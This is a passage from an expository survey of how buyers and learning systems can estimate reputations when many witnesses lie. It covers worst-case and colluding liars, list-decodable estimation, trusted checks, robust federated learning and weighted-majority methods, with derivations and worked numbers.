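A buyer usually cares more about the seller's success rate than about what one witness saw. Liars can hide the rate completely under exactly the same condition, but above the threshold the level strategy is no longer the best way to hide it. In an example with two orders, where two thirds of the witnesses are honest, the level strategy leaks 0.219 bits about the rate and another strategy leaks 0.193. Under that other strategy, a liar who saw two failures claims two successes 71% of the time and one success otherwise. Favoring two successes makes sense because one success is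 closer to what the liar saw, so claiming it reveals more about the seller. Wang and colleagues have no formula for the best strategy in this case and search for it numerically.

### Testing trust models against the worst case

Wang and colleagues used these strategies to test three trust models. TRAVOS rates a witness by the accuracy of its past reports. BLADE learns how each witness turns experiences into ratings, so it can use reports from a witness who always says the opposite of the truth. MET uses an evolutionary algorithm to choose whom to trust. Wang and colleagues' own method, *induced trust computation* (ITC), assumes that liars use the worst-case strategy and calculates how likely each success rate is, given the report.

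In each run, they drew a success rate at random, simulated the witness's orders and gave the models one report. They scored each model by *cross entropy*, which is high when a model gives a low probability to the true success rate. Lower scores are better, and a model that treats every success rate as equally likely scores 0.

When the honest share was at or below $1/(n+1)$, ITC ignored the report and scored 0, the best possible score against an attack that leaks no information. Above that threshold, it scored better than the other three models with both three and ten orders per witness, although TRAVOS and MET caught up when nearly all witnesses were honest. As the honest share rose from zero, TRAVOS and MET at first became less accurate because they relied too heavily on the reports, as BLADE also did.

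This comparison favours ITC, which was given both the honest share and the liars' exact strategy. A more informative test used ninety randomly generated strategies, mixed in varying proportions with the worst case. ITC still assumed the worst case, but its predictions were closer to the truth than the other models'. It also improved on TRAVOS and MET when it used their estimates of the honest share, although errors in those estimates made it less accurate.

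The tests don't cover liars who coordinate. Wang and colleagues assume that each witness lies independently, and they leave collusion to later work.

### Does collusion make liars stronger?

Wang, Muller and colleagues study that problem in *Quantifying Robustness of Trust Systems against Collusive Unfair Rating Attacks*. In their model, each of $m$ witnesses has a good or bad opinion, and $k$ of them collude. The asker knows $k$ but not which witnesses collude, and tries to work out what all $m$ witnesses really think. Each opinion is equally likely to be good or bad and is independent of the others, so the asker starts with $m$ bits of uncertainty.

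The colluders can falsify at most $k$ ratings, so the true opinions differ from the ratings in at most $k$ places. The strongest attack makes all the combinations that fit this description equally likely. It leaks

$$m-\log_2\sum_{i=0}^{k}\binom{m}{i}$$

bits. (The theorem as printed gives a different expression, but this one matches the paper's worked figures.)

With four witnesses and two colluders, 11 of the 16 possible combinations remain, and the leakage is 0.54 bits. Each colluder tells the truth 3/11 of the time. If both always lied, the asker would know that exactly two ratings were false, so only six combinations would remain and the leakage would rise to 1.42 bits.

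Researchers have often tested trust models against much weaker attacks. Wang and colleagues calculate the leakage when colluders always praise the target, an attack that Weng and others used in 2010 to test a trust model. For 100 witnesses, the next table compares that leakage with the leakage under the strongest attack, calculated from the formula above.

| Colluders | Bits leaked if they always praise | Bits leaked by the strongest attack |
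|---|---|---|
| 20 | 61.1 | 30.7 |
| 40 | 39.7 | 5.1 |
| 60 | 23.7 | 0.03 |
| 80 | 10.8 | under 0.001 |

A model that copes with 60 witnesses who praise everything has therefore passed a fairly easy test.

Wang and colleagues also find that collusion adds little to an attack's strength. With 30 witnesses, ten of whom lie, the strongest independent attack leaks 4.379 bits and the strongest collusive attack leaks 4.340, a difference they call "surprisingly small".

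Collusion can matter more in other reputation systems than it does in this model, where honest witnesses' opinions are independent and colluders therefore have no common truth to imitate. When honest witnesses all report the same fact, colluders can back a false answer and look just like an honest group.

Suppose that 30 of 100 witnesses correctly say that a seller's main fault is damage, and 70 liars all say late delivery. An asker who assumed that the liars chose independently and evenly among the false answers would count each vote as evidence for the fault it names. Together, the 100 votes would give odds of more than two billion to one in favour of late delivery. The asker would do better to conclude only that either answer could be true.

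### Returning a list instead of one answer

*List-decodable estimation* is the statistical version of this idea. The asker returns a short list of answers and guarantees only that at least one is close to the truth. Balcan and others introduced it in 2008. *Learning from Untrusted Data* (Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant, 2016) showed that it works for data with many attributes even when most of the data is false.

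The list must have about $1/\alpha$ answers. If 25% of witnesses are honest, the liars can split into three groups of the same size, each reporting exactly what honest witnesses would report if a different answer were true. Any of the four groups could be the honest one, so the list must include all four answers to be sure of containing the true one.

A list of about this length is also sufficient. Charikar and colleagues' method ends by choosing answers that each have almost $\alpha n$ witnesses nearby, without counting any witness twice. If each answer needs at least $(1-\gamma)\alpha n$ witnesses, there is room for at most

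$$\left\lfloor\frac{1}{(1-\gamma)\alpha}\right\rfloor$$

answers. With 30% honest witnesses and $\gamma=0.1$, that is three. Requiring more support (a smaller $\gamma$) can shorten the list, but it weakens the guarantee on accuracy.

Finding these groups is hard when each report covers many attributes. The method first gives every witness its own estimate of the target's reputation, choosing estimates that fit the witnesses' reports but penalising them for spreading out. If a few witnesses force the estimates to spread too far, the method gives those witnesses less weight. It then sorts the remaining estimates into clusters and repeats the process within each cluster. Liars who stay close to the honest reports do little damage, and those who move far away end up in a separate cluster.

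If honest ratings have a standard deviation of at most $\sigma$ in every direction, the best answer on the list is within $\sigma\sqrt{\log(2/\alpha)/\alpha}$ of the truth, ignoring a constant factor. When at least 51% of witnesses are honest, the list needs only one answer.

*List-Decodable Robust Mean Estimation and Learning Mixtures of Spherical Gaussians* (2017) gives the best possible accuracy. For normally distributed ratings with a standard deviation of 1, the error is of order $\sqrt{\log(1/\alpha)}$. If the asker knows only that the $k$th moment is bounded, for even $k$, the error is of order $\alpha^{-1/k}$. If 1% of witnesses are honest ($\alpha = 0.01$), the errors are about 2 for normal ratings and 10 when only the variance is bounded ($k = 2$), ignoring constants. Consulting more witnesses doesn't remove this error, as with the error floors for a minority of liars.

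### What would a more accurate list cost?

An error of two standard deviations may be too large to be useful. Chen, Compton and colleagues (2025), in *High-Accuracy List-Decodable Mean Estimation*, ask how long the list must be to reach any chosen accuracy.

They begin by defining which answers remain possible. Suppose that $D(x)$ is the density of all reports at the point $x$, and $N_\mu(x)$ is the density that honest reports would have if the true reputation were $\mu$. They call $\mu$ *α-consistent* if

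$$D(x)\ge\alpha N_\mu(x)\quad\text{for every }x.$$

In other words, there must be enough reports everywhere to include an honest group centred on $\mu$.

There can't be many α-consistent answers that are far apart. Suppose every pair is at least $10\sqrt{\log(1/\alpha)}$ standard deviations apart, and each report is assigned to the nearest answer. An honest group centred on any of the answers would have at least half its reports assigned to that answer, so each answer must receive at least a share $\alpha/2$ of all reports. With $4/\alpha$ answers, this would require at least twice as many reports as there are, so there must be fewer than $4/\alpha$ answers.

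This gives a short list but a large error. For normal ratings with a standard deviation of 1, Chen and colleagues prove that getting within a smaller distance $\delta$ of the truth takes a list of size

$$\exp\!\left(\Theta\!\left(\frac{\log^2(1/\alpha)}{\delta^2}\right)\right),$$

where $\Theta$ hides constant factors. The length doesn't depend on the number of attributes, and nobody had previously shown that such a list exists. But it grows extremely quickly as the error shrinks. If the constants stay the same, halving the error raises the length to the fourth power, so a list of 100 answers becomes a list of 100 million.

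The problem is much less serious for a single rating. The possible values lie in a limited part of the scale, so an asker can list values at regular intervals, and halving the interval only doubles the list. The very long lists arise when a reputation has many attributes. Chen and colleagues also give an algorithm that runs in polynomial time for a fixed honest share and accuracy, but its running time grows very fast as either one shrinks, so the algorithm is probably of little practical use for reputation systems.

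### How many answers can coordinated liars keep possible?

Neither Wang and colleagues nor Charikar and colleagues connect the threshold of $1/(n+1)$ to the length of the list. The derivation below is original and uses only counting.

Suppose there are $M$ possible answers. A fraction $\alpha$ of the witnesses are honest, and they all report the true answer. The other $1-\alpha$ are liars who know everything and coordinate. The asker knows $\alpha$.

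An answer is possible exactly when at least a share $\alpha$ of the witnesses report it. With less support it can't be true, because the honest witnesses alone would provide that much. With enough support it could be true, since its supporters could include all the honest witnesses and everyone else could be lying. The shares add up to 1, so at most $\lfloor 1/\alpha\rfloor$ answers are possible. There are only $M$ answers to begin with, so the number that remain is at most

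$$K=\min\!\left(M,\left\lfloor\frac{1}{\alpha}\right\rfloor\right).$$

Liars can always reach this limit, apart from rounding when the witnesses don't divide evenly. They choose $K-1$ false answers and arrange their reports so that each of these and the true answer gets a $1/K$ share of all reports. They can do this because the honest share $\alpha$ is never more than $1/K$. The asker receives the same reports whichever of the $K$ answers is true, so no rule can guarantee more than a $1/K$ chance of picking the right one.

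If more than half of the witnesses are honest, $K$ is 1 and the asker can be certain, which matches the one-half limit. If the honest share is $1/M$ or less, $K$ equals $M$ and the asker learns nothing, which matches Wang and colleagues' threshold with $M=n+1$. Between these limits, the asker can always rule out something but can't be sure of the truth.

The next table applies this to a question with five possible answers. The last column assumes that all five were equally likely at the start and that the liars choose among the false answers at random.

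| Honest share | Answers that can remain | Most the asker can learn |
|---|---|---|
| Above 1/2 | 1 | 2.32 bits |
| Above 1/3, up to 1/2 | 2 | 1.32 bits |
| Above 1/4, up to 1/3 | 3 | 0.74 bits |
| Above 1/5, up to 1/4 | 4 | 0.32 bits |
| 1/5 or less | 5 | 0 bits |

Suppose 90 of 300 witnesses are honest ($\alpha=0.3$). If each liar independently uses the level strategy, the true fault gets 90 votes and each false one gets about 52. A false one would need 90 of the 210 lies to tie, which practically never happens by chance, so the true fault is easy to identify.

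If the liars coordinate instead, 100 of them name one false fault, 100 name another, and the remaining ten join the honest witnesses in naming the true one, so each of the three faults gets 100 votes. With 3 million witnesses in the same proportions, the three faults would still tie, and the asker would have no better than a one-in-three chance of choosing correctly.

When an asker can consult many witnesses, leakage per report is a poor guide to how dangerous an attack is. A single report leaks 0.070 bits under the coordinated attack and 0.041 under the level strategy, which makes the coordinated attack look weaker. But liars using the level strategy act independently, so the leaked information accumulates until the asker knows the answer. Under the coordinated attack, later reports mostly repeat what earlier ones revealed, and the total never exceeds 0.74 bits.

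### Setting the threshold for the list

The derivation assumes that the asker knows what share of the witnesses are honest, but a cautiously low estimate is enough. If the asker assumes 20% when the real share is 30%, the list still includes the truth, though it may contain up to five answers instead of three.

Overestimating the share of honest witnesses is much more dangerous than underestimating it. Suppose the asker requires 35% support, the true answer has 30%, and all the liars back the same false answer. The asker then discards the true answer and keeps only the false one, which looks certain because no other answer remains.

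If an asker draws 100 witnesses at random from a crowd in which 30% are honest, the sample might by chance contain only 22 honest witnesses. To keep the true answer about 99% of the time, the asker should require only 20 votes per answer, but coordinated liars can then keep all five answers on the list. With 1,000 witnesses, requiring 266 votes keeps the true answer about as reliably and leaves at most three answers. Adding more witnesses doesn't lower that limit.

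A list of possible answers does not protect against unlimited fake accounts. With 99 fake accounts for every honest witness, the list may hold up to 100 answers, and for most questions a list that long rules out nothing.

### Using the list

An asker can sometimes act without knowing which answer is true. If a buyer knows that a seller's main fault is late delivery, damage or missing goods, but not which, the buyer can order early and insure the parcel. The buyer doesn't need to take precautions against wrong items or overcharging, because the list has ruled them out.

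The safest policy is to avoid a seller if any of the success rates on the list is below the buyer's minimum. A buyer who wants a rate of at least 0.7 can go ahead if the list is 0.95, 0.85 and 0.75, without deciding which is correct, but should go elsewhere if it is 0.95, 0.85 and 0.2. If the list is only approximately right, the buyer also has to allow for its error.

This policy protects buyers from false praise, but it lets bad-mouthers block good sellers. If an answer needs support from 30% of witnesses to make the list, a competitor who controls 30% of a good seller's witnesses can put a terrible success rate on it. That may be acceptable where there are many sellers, since the buyer only needs to find one without a bad answer. It would work poorly in a market with two sellers who each pay people to attack the other. A buyer who would lose little from a bad order may reasonably take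 the risk of buying despite a bad answer.

A list can also be more informative than an average when honest witnesses disagree. Charikar and colleagues point out that their method can separate several honest groups by treating each in turn as the honest data and the rest as false. The seller described earlier fills 90% of some buyers' orders and 30% of others', so the list could contain both figures, and both would be correct. The lower figure might also come from liars, but either possibility is worth investigating before placing an order.

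A short list also makes investigation easier, because the asker only needs enough evidence of its own to tell the remaining answers apart. Inspecting one parcel might rule out damage, and a few test orders can usually distinguish a success rate of 0.9 from one of 0.2.

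## How much trusted evidence does it take to overrule a lying majority?

Suppose most of a seller's witnesses may be lying, and an asker has narrowed the seller's success rate down to two candidates, 0.9 and 0.7. It can place test orders of its own and pick whichever candidate is closer to the share that succeed. It then picks the wrong one only if that share is off by at least 0.1 in one particular direction. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far an average strays from its expected value, the probability of this after $t$ orders is at most

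$$\exp(-2t\times 0.1^2).$$

The asker needs 150 orders to bring this down to 5%. An asker who ignored the witnesses and estimated the rate to within 0.1 would need 185, because its estimate could be off in either direction. If the candidates were 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, the bound would require 185 orders even with the witnesses, since 0.7 has a neighbour on each side. Hoeffding's bound is cautious and fewer orders are enough in practice, but the asker still needs a large share of the orders it would need without witnesses.

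The asker needs much less trusted evidence per target when the same witnesses report on many targets. Suppose 1,000 witnesses each call 10,000 sellers good or bad. Of these, 250 are honest, and the rest form three camps of 250, each giving its own false account in which at least 20% of the verdicts are wrong. The asker thoroughly inspects 20 sellers chosen at random. Each false account has at most a 1.2% chance of matching all 20 inspections ($0.8^{20}$), so the chance that at least one of the three matches is below 4%. If none does, only the honest account remains, and the asker can believe it about all 10,000 sellers. Twenty inspections would still be enough with a million sellers.

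Charikar and colleagues call this kind of problem the *semi-verified model*. The asker has a large set of reports, of which only a share $\alpha$ are honest, and a few observations that it can vouch for. The model is closely related to list-decodable estimation. An asker with a list of $L$ answers should need only about $\log L$ verified observations to choose among them. Conversely, an asker with a method that works with $v$ verified observations can produce a list without any, by drawing random groups of $v$ reports and running the method on each group as if it were verified. After about $(1/\alpha)^v$ groups, at least one is likely to be entirely honest. With 30% honest witnesses and $v=3$, the list has about 37 answers.

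### Finding the honest group when ratings are sparse

Most witnesses have dealt with only a few targets. *Avoiding Imposters and Delinquents* (Steinhardt, Valiant and Charikar, 2016) shows that an asker can find the best targets even if most witnesses lie. In its model, at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the $n$ witnesses are reliable. The reliable witnesses' ratings, from 0 to 1, match the asker's own judgement on average, and their errors are independent. The other witnesses may collude and may know how the reliable ones behave. The asker wants to find the best fraction $\beta$ of the $m$ targets.

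The ratings form a matrix with one row for each witness and one column for each target, and most of its entries are empty. If each witness rates 20 of 10,000 targets at random, two witnesses share only 0.04 targets on average, so the asker can't compare them directly.

If the matrix were full, the reliable witnesses' rows would resemble each other and form one cluster of at least $\alpha n$ rows. As with the lists of possible answers, there can be at most $1/\alpha$ separate clusters of that size, or three if 30% of witnesses are reliable. The asker could compare each large cluster with a few of the asker's own ratings and keep the one that matches them best.

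The actual procedure gets round the missing entries as follows:

1. The asker assigns each witness about $k$ random targets, collects the ratings $A_{ij}$ and enters 0 wherever witness $i$ did not rate target $j$.
2. A computer finds a second matrix $M$ of the same shape, with entries between 0 and 1. The entry $M_{ij}$ estimates how firmly target $j$ belongs among witness $i$'s favourites. The computer chooses $M$ to maximise $\sum_{ij}A_{ij}M_{ij}$, subject to two limits described below.
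3. After all the witnesses have reported, the asker rates about $k_0$ random targets itself.
4. It scores each row of $M$ by adding up its own ratings of that row's favourites, and averages the $\alpha n$ rows with the highest scores.
5. It rounds this average, partly at random, to a definite list of at most $\beta m$ targets. It checks the list against a second batch of its own ratings and rounds again if the list does much worse than the average did.

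The first limit in step 2 caps the sum of each row of $M$ at $\beta m$. Without it, a spammer could give half the targets the highest rating and the rest the lowest. If only 10% of targets are good, the spammer would give five times as many high ratings as an honest witness and gain undue influence.

The second limit makes the method *low-rank*. If all witnesses had the same favourites, every row of $M$ would be identical, and the matrix would have rank 1. The *nuclear norm*, which is the sum of a matrix's singular values, is a substitute for rank that computers can handle efficiently. The limit on it is

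$$\frac{2}{\alpha\tau}\sqrt{\alpha\beta nm},$$

where $\tau$ is the loss of quality the asker will accept. (The paper writes this as $\varepsilon$, which here stands for the corrupt share.) Under this limit, $M$ can't give every witness a separate set of favourites based on a handful of noisy ratings. Many witnesses have to share a few patterns, so each row draws on the ratings of others who seem to agree. A witness who rated 20 targets therefore ends up with an estimated opinion of all 10,000.

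Liars can exploit this pooling by imitating the honest group about $1/\alpha$ times, each time with the targets shuffled. The square root in the limit is the honest group's own nuclear norm, and the factor $1/\alpha$ is needed to leave room for the copies. The remaining factor of $2/\tau$ keeps the liars from influencing the honest rows too much, although Steinhardt and colleagues don't know whether it has to be that large.

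When fewer than half of the witnesses are reliable, the asker can't skip steps 3 and 4. The shuffled copies differ from the honest group only in which targets they favour, so the asker can't tell from the reports alone which group is honest. Step 4 may still select some liars, but only those whose favourites also do well by the asker's own ratings.

### What the guarantee costs

When there are as many targets as witnesses, the chosen targets are on average at most $\tau$ worse than the true best ones, with a probability of at least 99%, if

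$$k\ge\frac{C_1}{\beta\alpha^3\tau^4}\qquad\text{and}\qquad k_0\ge\frac{C_2\log(1/(\alpha\beta\tau))}{\beta\tau^2}.$$

Here $k$ is the number of ratings each witness gives, $k_0$ is the number the asker makes, and $C_1$ and $C_2$ are constants that the proof does not specify. Neither bound contains $n$, so nobody has to make more ratings as the market grows. If targets outnumber witnesses, $k$ rises in proportion to $m/n$, the ratio of targets to witnesses, because somebody has to rate each target, but $k_0$ stays the same.

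The number of ratings required can still be large. Suppose 30% of witnesses are reliable and the asker wants the better half of the targets, with a loss of at most 0.1. Ignoring constant factors, the asker makes about 840 ratings and each witness about 740,000. Steinhardt and colleagues think the bound on $k$ is probably loose, and they suggest a formula they hope is achievable, which would cut the 740,000 to about 400. The asker's 840 leaves less room for improvement, because when $\alpha\le\beta$ any method needs at least on the order of $1/(\beta\tau^2)$ ratings, which is 200 here.

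Reliable witnesses may be harsher or more lenient than the asker, as long as they rank the targets in roughly the same order. The guarantee weakens as their agreement with the asker falls. Suppose every target is either good or bad, and reliable witnesses agree with the asker only 60% of the time. Their average rating is 0.6 for a good target and 0.4 for a bad one, so the gap between the ratings is a fifth of the true difference. The guaranteed loss then rises from $\tau$ to $6\tau$. A smaller $\tau$ can offset this increase, but under the proven bound each witness would have to give about 1,300 times as many ratings.

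### When honest witnesses are very rare

An asker can sometimes succeed with far fewer honest witnesses. Meister and Valiant (2017), in *A Data Prism*, assume that each witness calls $r$ random targets good or bad, and that an honest witness is wrong about each one with probability $e$. With enough witnesses, a fixed number of checks lets the asker judge almost all the targets correctly if

$$\alpha>\frac{1}{(2-2e)^r}.$$

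If everyone rates ten targets, the honest share of witnesses has to exceed 1/1,024 when honest witnesses never make mistakes, and about 1/357 when they are wrong 10% of the time.

When $r=2$, each pair of sellers has four possible combinations of verdicts. If 30% of witnesses are honest and never wrong, the true combination gets more than a quarter of the reviews for that pair. The asker can therefore safely rule out every combination with a quarter or less. This always removes at least one, since four shares can't all exceed a quarter. After doing this for every pair, the asker keeps only the complete sets of verdicts that fit the remaining combinations. These sets fall into a limited number of groups with nearly identical verdicts, and the asker uses its checks to find the right group. For example, if only "both good" and "both bad" survive for every pair, then either all the sellers are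 good or all are bad, and checking one seller is enough to tell which.

A witness who rates $r$ targets has $2^r$ possible reports, so the formula extends the earlier limit of 1 divided by the number of possible reports. At the threshold, liars can again remove all the information, so Meister and Valiant's result is the best possible.

It is also far from practical. For $m$ targets and $r$ ratings per witness, the proof requires on the order of $m^r$ witnesses, so that enough of them have rated each combination of targets. With 1,000 sellers, this means a million witnesses if each rates two sellers and $10^{30}$ if each rates ten. The number of checks is more reasonable. With ten ratings per witness and 5% wrong verdicts, about 660 checks are enough, ignoring constants, but only with a very slow method. The fast method needs a number of checks that grows roughly as $4^r$, which is about a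 million at $r=10$.

A few errors are also unavoidable. Suppose the reports prove only that at most nine sellers are bad. Any bad sellers could be anywhere in the market, so the asker would have to check almost everyone to find them.

### Removing liars one test at a time

An asker can use its checks to expel individual witnesses instead of choosing between whole groups. Zeng and Shen (2023) do this in *Semi-Verified PAC Learning from the Crowd*, where they train a program to classify items using labels from hired workers. The checks come from a trusted expert who can label a few items correctly.

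Suppose 20% of the workers are honest and never wrong. At most 80% can then support a false label, so any label with more than 80% support must be correct and needs no check. If the larger side has less than 80%, the asker consults the expert and removes everyone who was wrong, which is always more than 20% of the remaining workers. After at most five such tests, the honest workers are in the majority. Liars can avoid being removed only by labelling items correctly, which does no harm.

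Zeng and Shen prove that a similar method works when honest workers make occasional mistakes, and that the number of expert labels needed doesn't grow with the size of the task. But if 80% of workers are liars, the guarantee requires the rest to be right more than 98.75% of the time on every item. That is a hard standard for people to meet. The paper mentions a survey in which over 60% of respondents honestly but wrongly agreed that Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania.

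### Servers that test updates on their own data

In federated learning, the server's trusted evidence is a small set of clean data. In *Zeno* (Xie, Koyejo and Gupta, 2018), the server tests each client's update on a sample from this set. The update's score is the amount by which it reduces the model's error on that sample, minus a penalty for the update's size. The server drops the $b$ lowest-scoring updates and averages the rest.

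Zeno is supposed to need only one honest client, but the server must set $b$, the number of updates it drops, to at least the number of faulty clients. Setting $b$ too high weakens the guarantee. With 12 faulty clients out of 20, the part of the proven error bound that never disappears is 20 times as large when the server drops 16 updates as when it drops 12. In experiments on CIFAR-10 with the same 12 faulty clients out of 20, Zeno was the only rule tested that always converged, even though the server scored each update on just four images. The faulty clients used flipped labels or reversed the sign of their gradients, and neither attack was designed to fool Zeno.

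*FLTrust* (Cao, Fang and colleagues, 2020) also tested its method against attacks designed to defeat it. The server collects about 100 clean examples and computes its own update from them. It gives each client a trust score, which is the cosine of the angle between the client's update and the server's, or zero if that cosine is negative. It then rescales every client's update to the length of its own, so that a client can't gain influence by sending a larger one, and averages the rescaled updates, weighted by trust score.

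A model trained this way to recognise handwritten digits had a 4% error rate when 60% of clients colluded against it, the same as plain averaging with no attack. In another version of the task, where clients had different mixes of digits, a model trained only on the server's 100 examples had a 21% error rate. FLTrust reduced that to 5%, or 6% under the strongest attacks by 20% of the clients. So the clients supplied most of the useful information, and the server's data mainly helped sort good updates from bad ones.

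*On Johnson-Lindenstrauss Transforms for Byzantine-Robust Optimization* (2026) reports a similar gain for another method that uses trusted images, when 60% of clients flip their labels:

| Trusted images | Best accuracy from these images alone | Accuracy with the clients' updates |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.287 | 0.894 |
| 1,500 | 0.609 | 0.913 |

Fifteen times as many trusted images made little difference to the combined method. It did matter that they covered every class of picture.

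The theory doesn't fully explain these gains. Cao and colleagues prove that FLTrust's error stays bounded no matter how many clients are malicious. Because the bound must hold even when every client is malicious, it can't guarantee a better model than the server could train on its own data, and it doesn't improve with the number of honest clients. The proof also assumes that the server's examples and every honest client's data come from the same distribution.

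Later papers criticise that assumption. *Bant* (2025) points out that methods like Zeno handle clients with different data only if the server has a representative sample of everyone's data, which is unrealistic because federated learning is meant to keep that data private. *XFED* (2026) finds that when too many of the server's examples belong to one class, FLTrust is less accurate even without an attack, and is also more vulnerable to attacks.

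Moderate lies can also earn a fair amount of trust. *FoggyTrust* (2026) extends FLTrust but does no better against flipped labels on two image datasets. The paper attributes this to the resulting updates being plausible and consistent with one another. In *Federated Art Chase* (2026), FLTrust never excluded a malicious client, because at least 64% of each one's data was clean. Malicious clients had average trust scores of 0.16 to 0.29, compared with 0.38 to 0.43 for honest ones. Their lower scores were still enough to keep the attacks from succeeding until every client was malicious.

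### Comparing reports with one's own experience

An asker can also filter reports about a single target by comparing them with what it already believes. Mundinger and Le Boudec (2007) study this *deviation test* in *Analysis of a Reputation System for Mobile Ad-Hoc Networks with Liars*, which considers wireless devices that pass on each other's messages. The asker's opinion is the share of good outcomes among the observations it has accepted, with older ones gradually counting for less. It always accepts its own observations, but accepts a report only if the report differs from its current opinion by at most $d$.

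In the main model, a share $q$ of the observations that reach the asker come from a liar who always reports complete failure. The rest are the asker's own. Let $p$ be the target's true success rate and $\omega$ the weight of a report relative to a direct observation. If $p>d$, the liar has no lasting effect as long as $q$ is below

$$q_c=\frac{p-d}{p-d+\omega d}.$$

With $p=0.8$, $d=0.4$ and $\omega=1$, the threshold is 0.5. Below it, the asker's opinion always ends up near 0.8.

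Above the threshold, a second, false opinion becomes stable. An asker whose opinion has fallen below $d$ accepts every lie, and the lies keep its opinion low. If 60% of observations are lies, this false opinion is 0.32. An asker that starts with a high opinion can stay near the truth, but one that starts low can get stuck at the false one. In simulations, chance eventually moved the asker's opinion back and forth between the two values. Simulations with ten honest users gave similar results, although the threshold seemed to depend on how often they made direct observations.

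The test works only if the liars are crude. Mundinger and Le Boudec leave strategic lying to later work, but a simple calculation shows its effect. Suppose a liar always reports 0.4 less than the asker's current opinion, and the asker counts a report of 0.3 as three tenths of a success. Every lie passes the test. If 20% of observations are lies, the asker's opinion settles at 0.7 instead of 0.8, and if half are lies, it settles at 0.4. A smaller $d$ would reduce the damage, but the asker would also reject honest reports whenever its first impression was wrong.

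This also takes a lot of trusted evidence, because the asker must keep making its own observations of each target. Checks that identify reliable witnesses help with targets the asker has never dealt with.

### Checks that liars can see coming

An asker that uses checks on some targets to decide which witnesses to trust about others has to assume that witnesses behave similarly on both. Suppose it tests only sellers whose goods cost less than \$50. Liars can pass every check by telling the truth about those sellers and lie about the expensive ones. However many cheap sellers the asker tests, the one-half limit still applies to the expensive ones, as if it had never checked anything.

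Steinhardt et al. and Xie et al. avoid this problem by choosing the checks at random after the reports are in. A liar then can't know which reports will be checked, but it can still often escape detection by lying rarely. A group that lies about only 1% of sellers has a 61% chance of passing 50 random checks, and the asker would need about 300 checks to have a 95% chance of catching it. If that 1% are the biggest sellers, the lies could be very profitable.

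An asker can respond by picking sellers to check at random, with each seller's chance proportional to the money at stake. If the biggest 1% of sellers receive 30% of the money, each check has a 30% chance of landing on one of them. Ten checks would then find none of them about 3% of the time.

Biased checks can be worse than predictable ones, because they can lead the asker to trust the wrong group. Meister and Valiant describe a useful version of this effect. A company with product ratings from the general public could hire a few students to rate a few random products, then use their answers to recover students' opinions of all the products. In a reputation system, this can happen by accident. If a seller neglects distant buyers and the asker places all its test orders from nearby, the checks will match nearby witnesses' reports, and the asker may dismiss honest complaints from far away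 as lies.

The seller may also recognise the asker's test orders and fill them with special care. Witnesses whom the seller has paid for praise would then pass the checks, while honest witnesses who complained would fail them. The asker would trust the liars more than if it had placed no test orders, so it needs to make its orders look like any other customer's.

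## Does a record of past accuracy remove the need for an honest majority?

An asker who buys regularly doesn't need separate test orders, because each purchase shows which witnesses were right about the seller. Suppose that before every purchase, 1,000 witnesses each call the seller good or bad, and the asker later finds out which it was. One witness is always right, but the asker doesn't know which one, and the other 999 may be colluding liars.

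Under the *halving* rule, the asker ignores anyone who has ever been wrong and follows the majority of the rest. Each mistake means that at least half of the remaining witnesses were wrong, so the asker drops them. After $m$ mistakes, at most $1000/2^m$ witnesses remain. The honest one is always among them, so $2^m$ can't exceed 1,000. The asker therefore makes at most nine mistakes, however many purchases it makes and whatever the liars do.

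If a share $\alpha$ of the witnesses are always right, the same argument shows that the asker makes at most $\log_2(1/\alpha)$ mistakes. The limit is zero mistakes when more than half are honest, one when 30% are, three when 10% are and six when 1% are. A lying majority can still fool the asker at first, as the one-half limit implies, but each time it does, the outcome shows which witnesses lied.

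No rule can do much better in the worst case. Kleinberg (2005), in *Online Decision Problems with Large Strategy Sets*, gives an example that works with 512 witnesses and nine purchases. There are 512 possible sequences of nine verdicts, and each witness gives a different one, so one witness must be right every time. If the asker's rule doesn't use randomness, some sequence of outcomes makes it wrong all nine times. If a coin toss decides each outcome, any rule, random or not, is wrong 4.5 times on average.

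### Witnesses who sometimes err

Honest witnesses make mistakes too, and the halving rule would drop them after the first one. *Weighted majority* reduces their influence instead. Every witness starts with a weight of 1, and the asker follows the side with more total weight. The asker then multiplies the weight of each witness who was wrong by $1-\eta$, where $\eta$ is a penalty between 0 and 1.

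When the asker errs, at least half of the total weight was on the wrong side, so the total shrinks by a factor of at least $1-\eta/2$. A witness who has erred $B$ times still has a weight of $(1-\eta)^B$, which can't exceed the total. If there are $n$ witnesses and the asker has made $A$ mistakes, then

$$(1-\eta)^B\le n\left(1-\frac{\eta}{2}\right)^A.$$

Kleinberg rearranges this into a simpler, slightly weaker bound:

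$$A\le\frac{2}{1-\eta}B+\frac{2\ln n}{\eta}.$$

Suppose the best of 1,000 witnesses is wrong 100 times and $\eta$ is 0.3. By the unsimplified inequality, the asker makes at most 261 mistakes, even if the other 999 witnesses are liars.

A rule without randomness can be forced to make twice as many mistakes as the best witness. If one witness always says "good" and another always says "bad", an adversary who can predict the asker's choice can make it wrong every time, even though one of the two witnesses is right at least half the time.

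The *Hedge* algorithm gets round this by choosing one witness at random, with probability proportional to weight, and following that witness. The expected number of mistakes is then less than

$$\frac{1}{1-\eta}B+\frac{\ln n}{\eta}.$$

In the same example, a slightly tighter version of this bound gives about 142 mistakes instead of 261. The adversary is allowed to know the weights, but not the asker's next random choice.

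Lies can still do harm under these bounds, because the bounds only compare the asker with the best witness. *Toward Optimal Adversarial Policies in the Multiplicative Learning System* (2020) models one honest but fallible witness and one liar who knows every outcome in advance and times its lies to do the most damage. *Malicious Experts versus the multiplicative weights algorithm in online prediction* (Bayraktar, 2020) finds that the standard algorithm can't resist a liar who decides each time whether to tell the truth, but that an adaptive version is asymptotically optimal.

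The choice of $\eta$ matters because extra mistakes can grow in proportion to the number of decisions if the penalty is fixed, but only with the square root of that number if the penalty is made smaller for longer series. With the smaller penalty and 1,000 witnesses, Hedge guarantees at most about 530 extra mistakes in 10,000 decisions (5.3%) and 5,300 in a million (0.5%).

### Earning influence

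With the halving rule, a million fake accounts would raise the limit only from 9 mistakes to 19, provided all the accounts existed from the start. But a seller can keep opening new accounts, each with a clean record, and the asker may then never stop making mistakes.

*Manipulation-Resistant Recommender Systems through Influence Limits* (Resnick and Sami, 2008) describes an *influence limiter* that gives newcomers almost no influence at first. After each witness rates an item, the limiter updates its prediction of how much the asker will like it. Once the asker has tried the item, the limiter credits each witness with the amount by which its rating reduced the prediction's error, or debits it for increasing the error.

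Suppose the prediction is 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, and a witness's rating moves it to 0.7. If the asker likes the item (a score of 1), the error has fallen from 0.5 to 0.3, so the witness earns 0.2. A witness who repeats earlier ratings barely changes the prediction and earns little.

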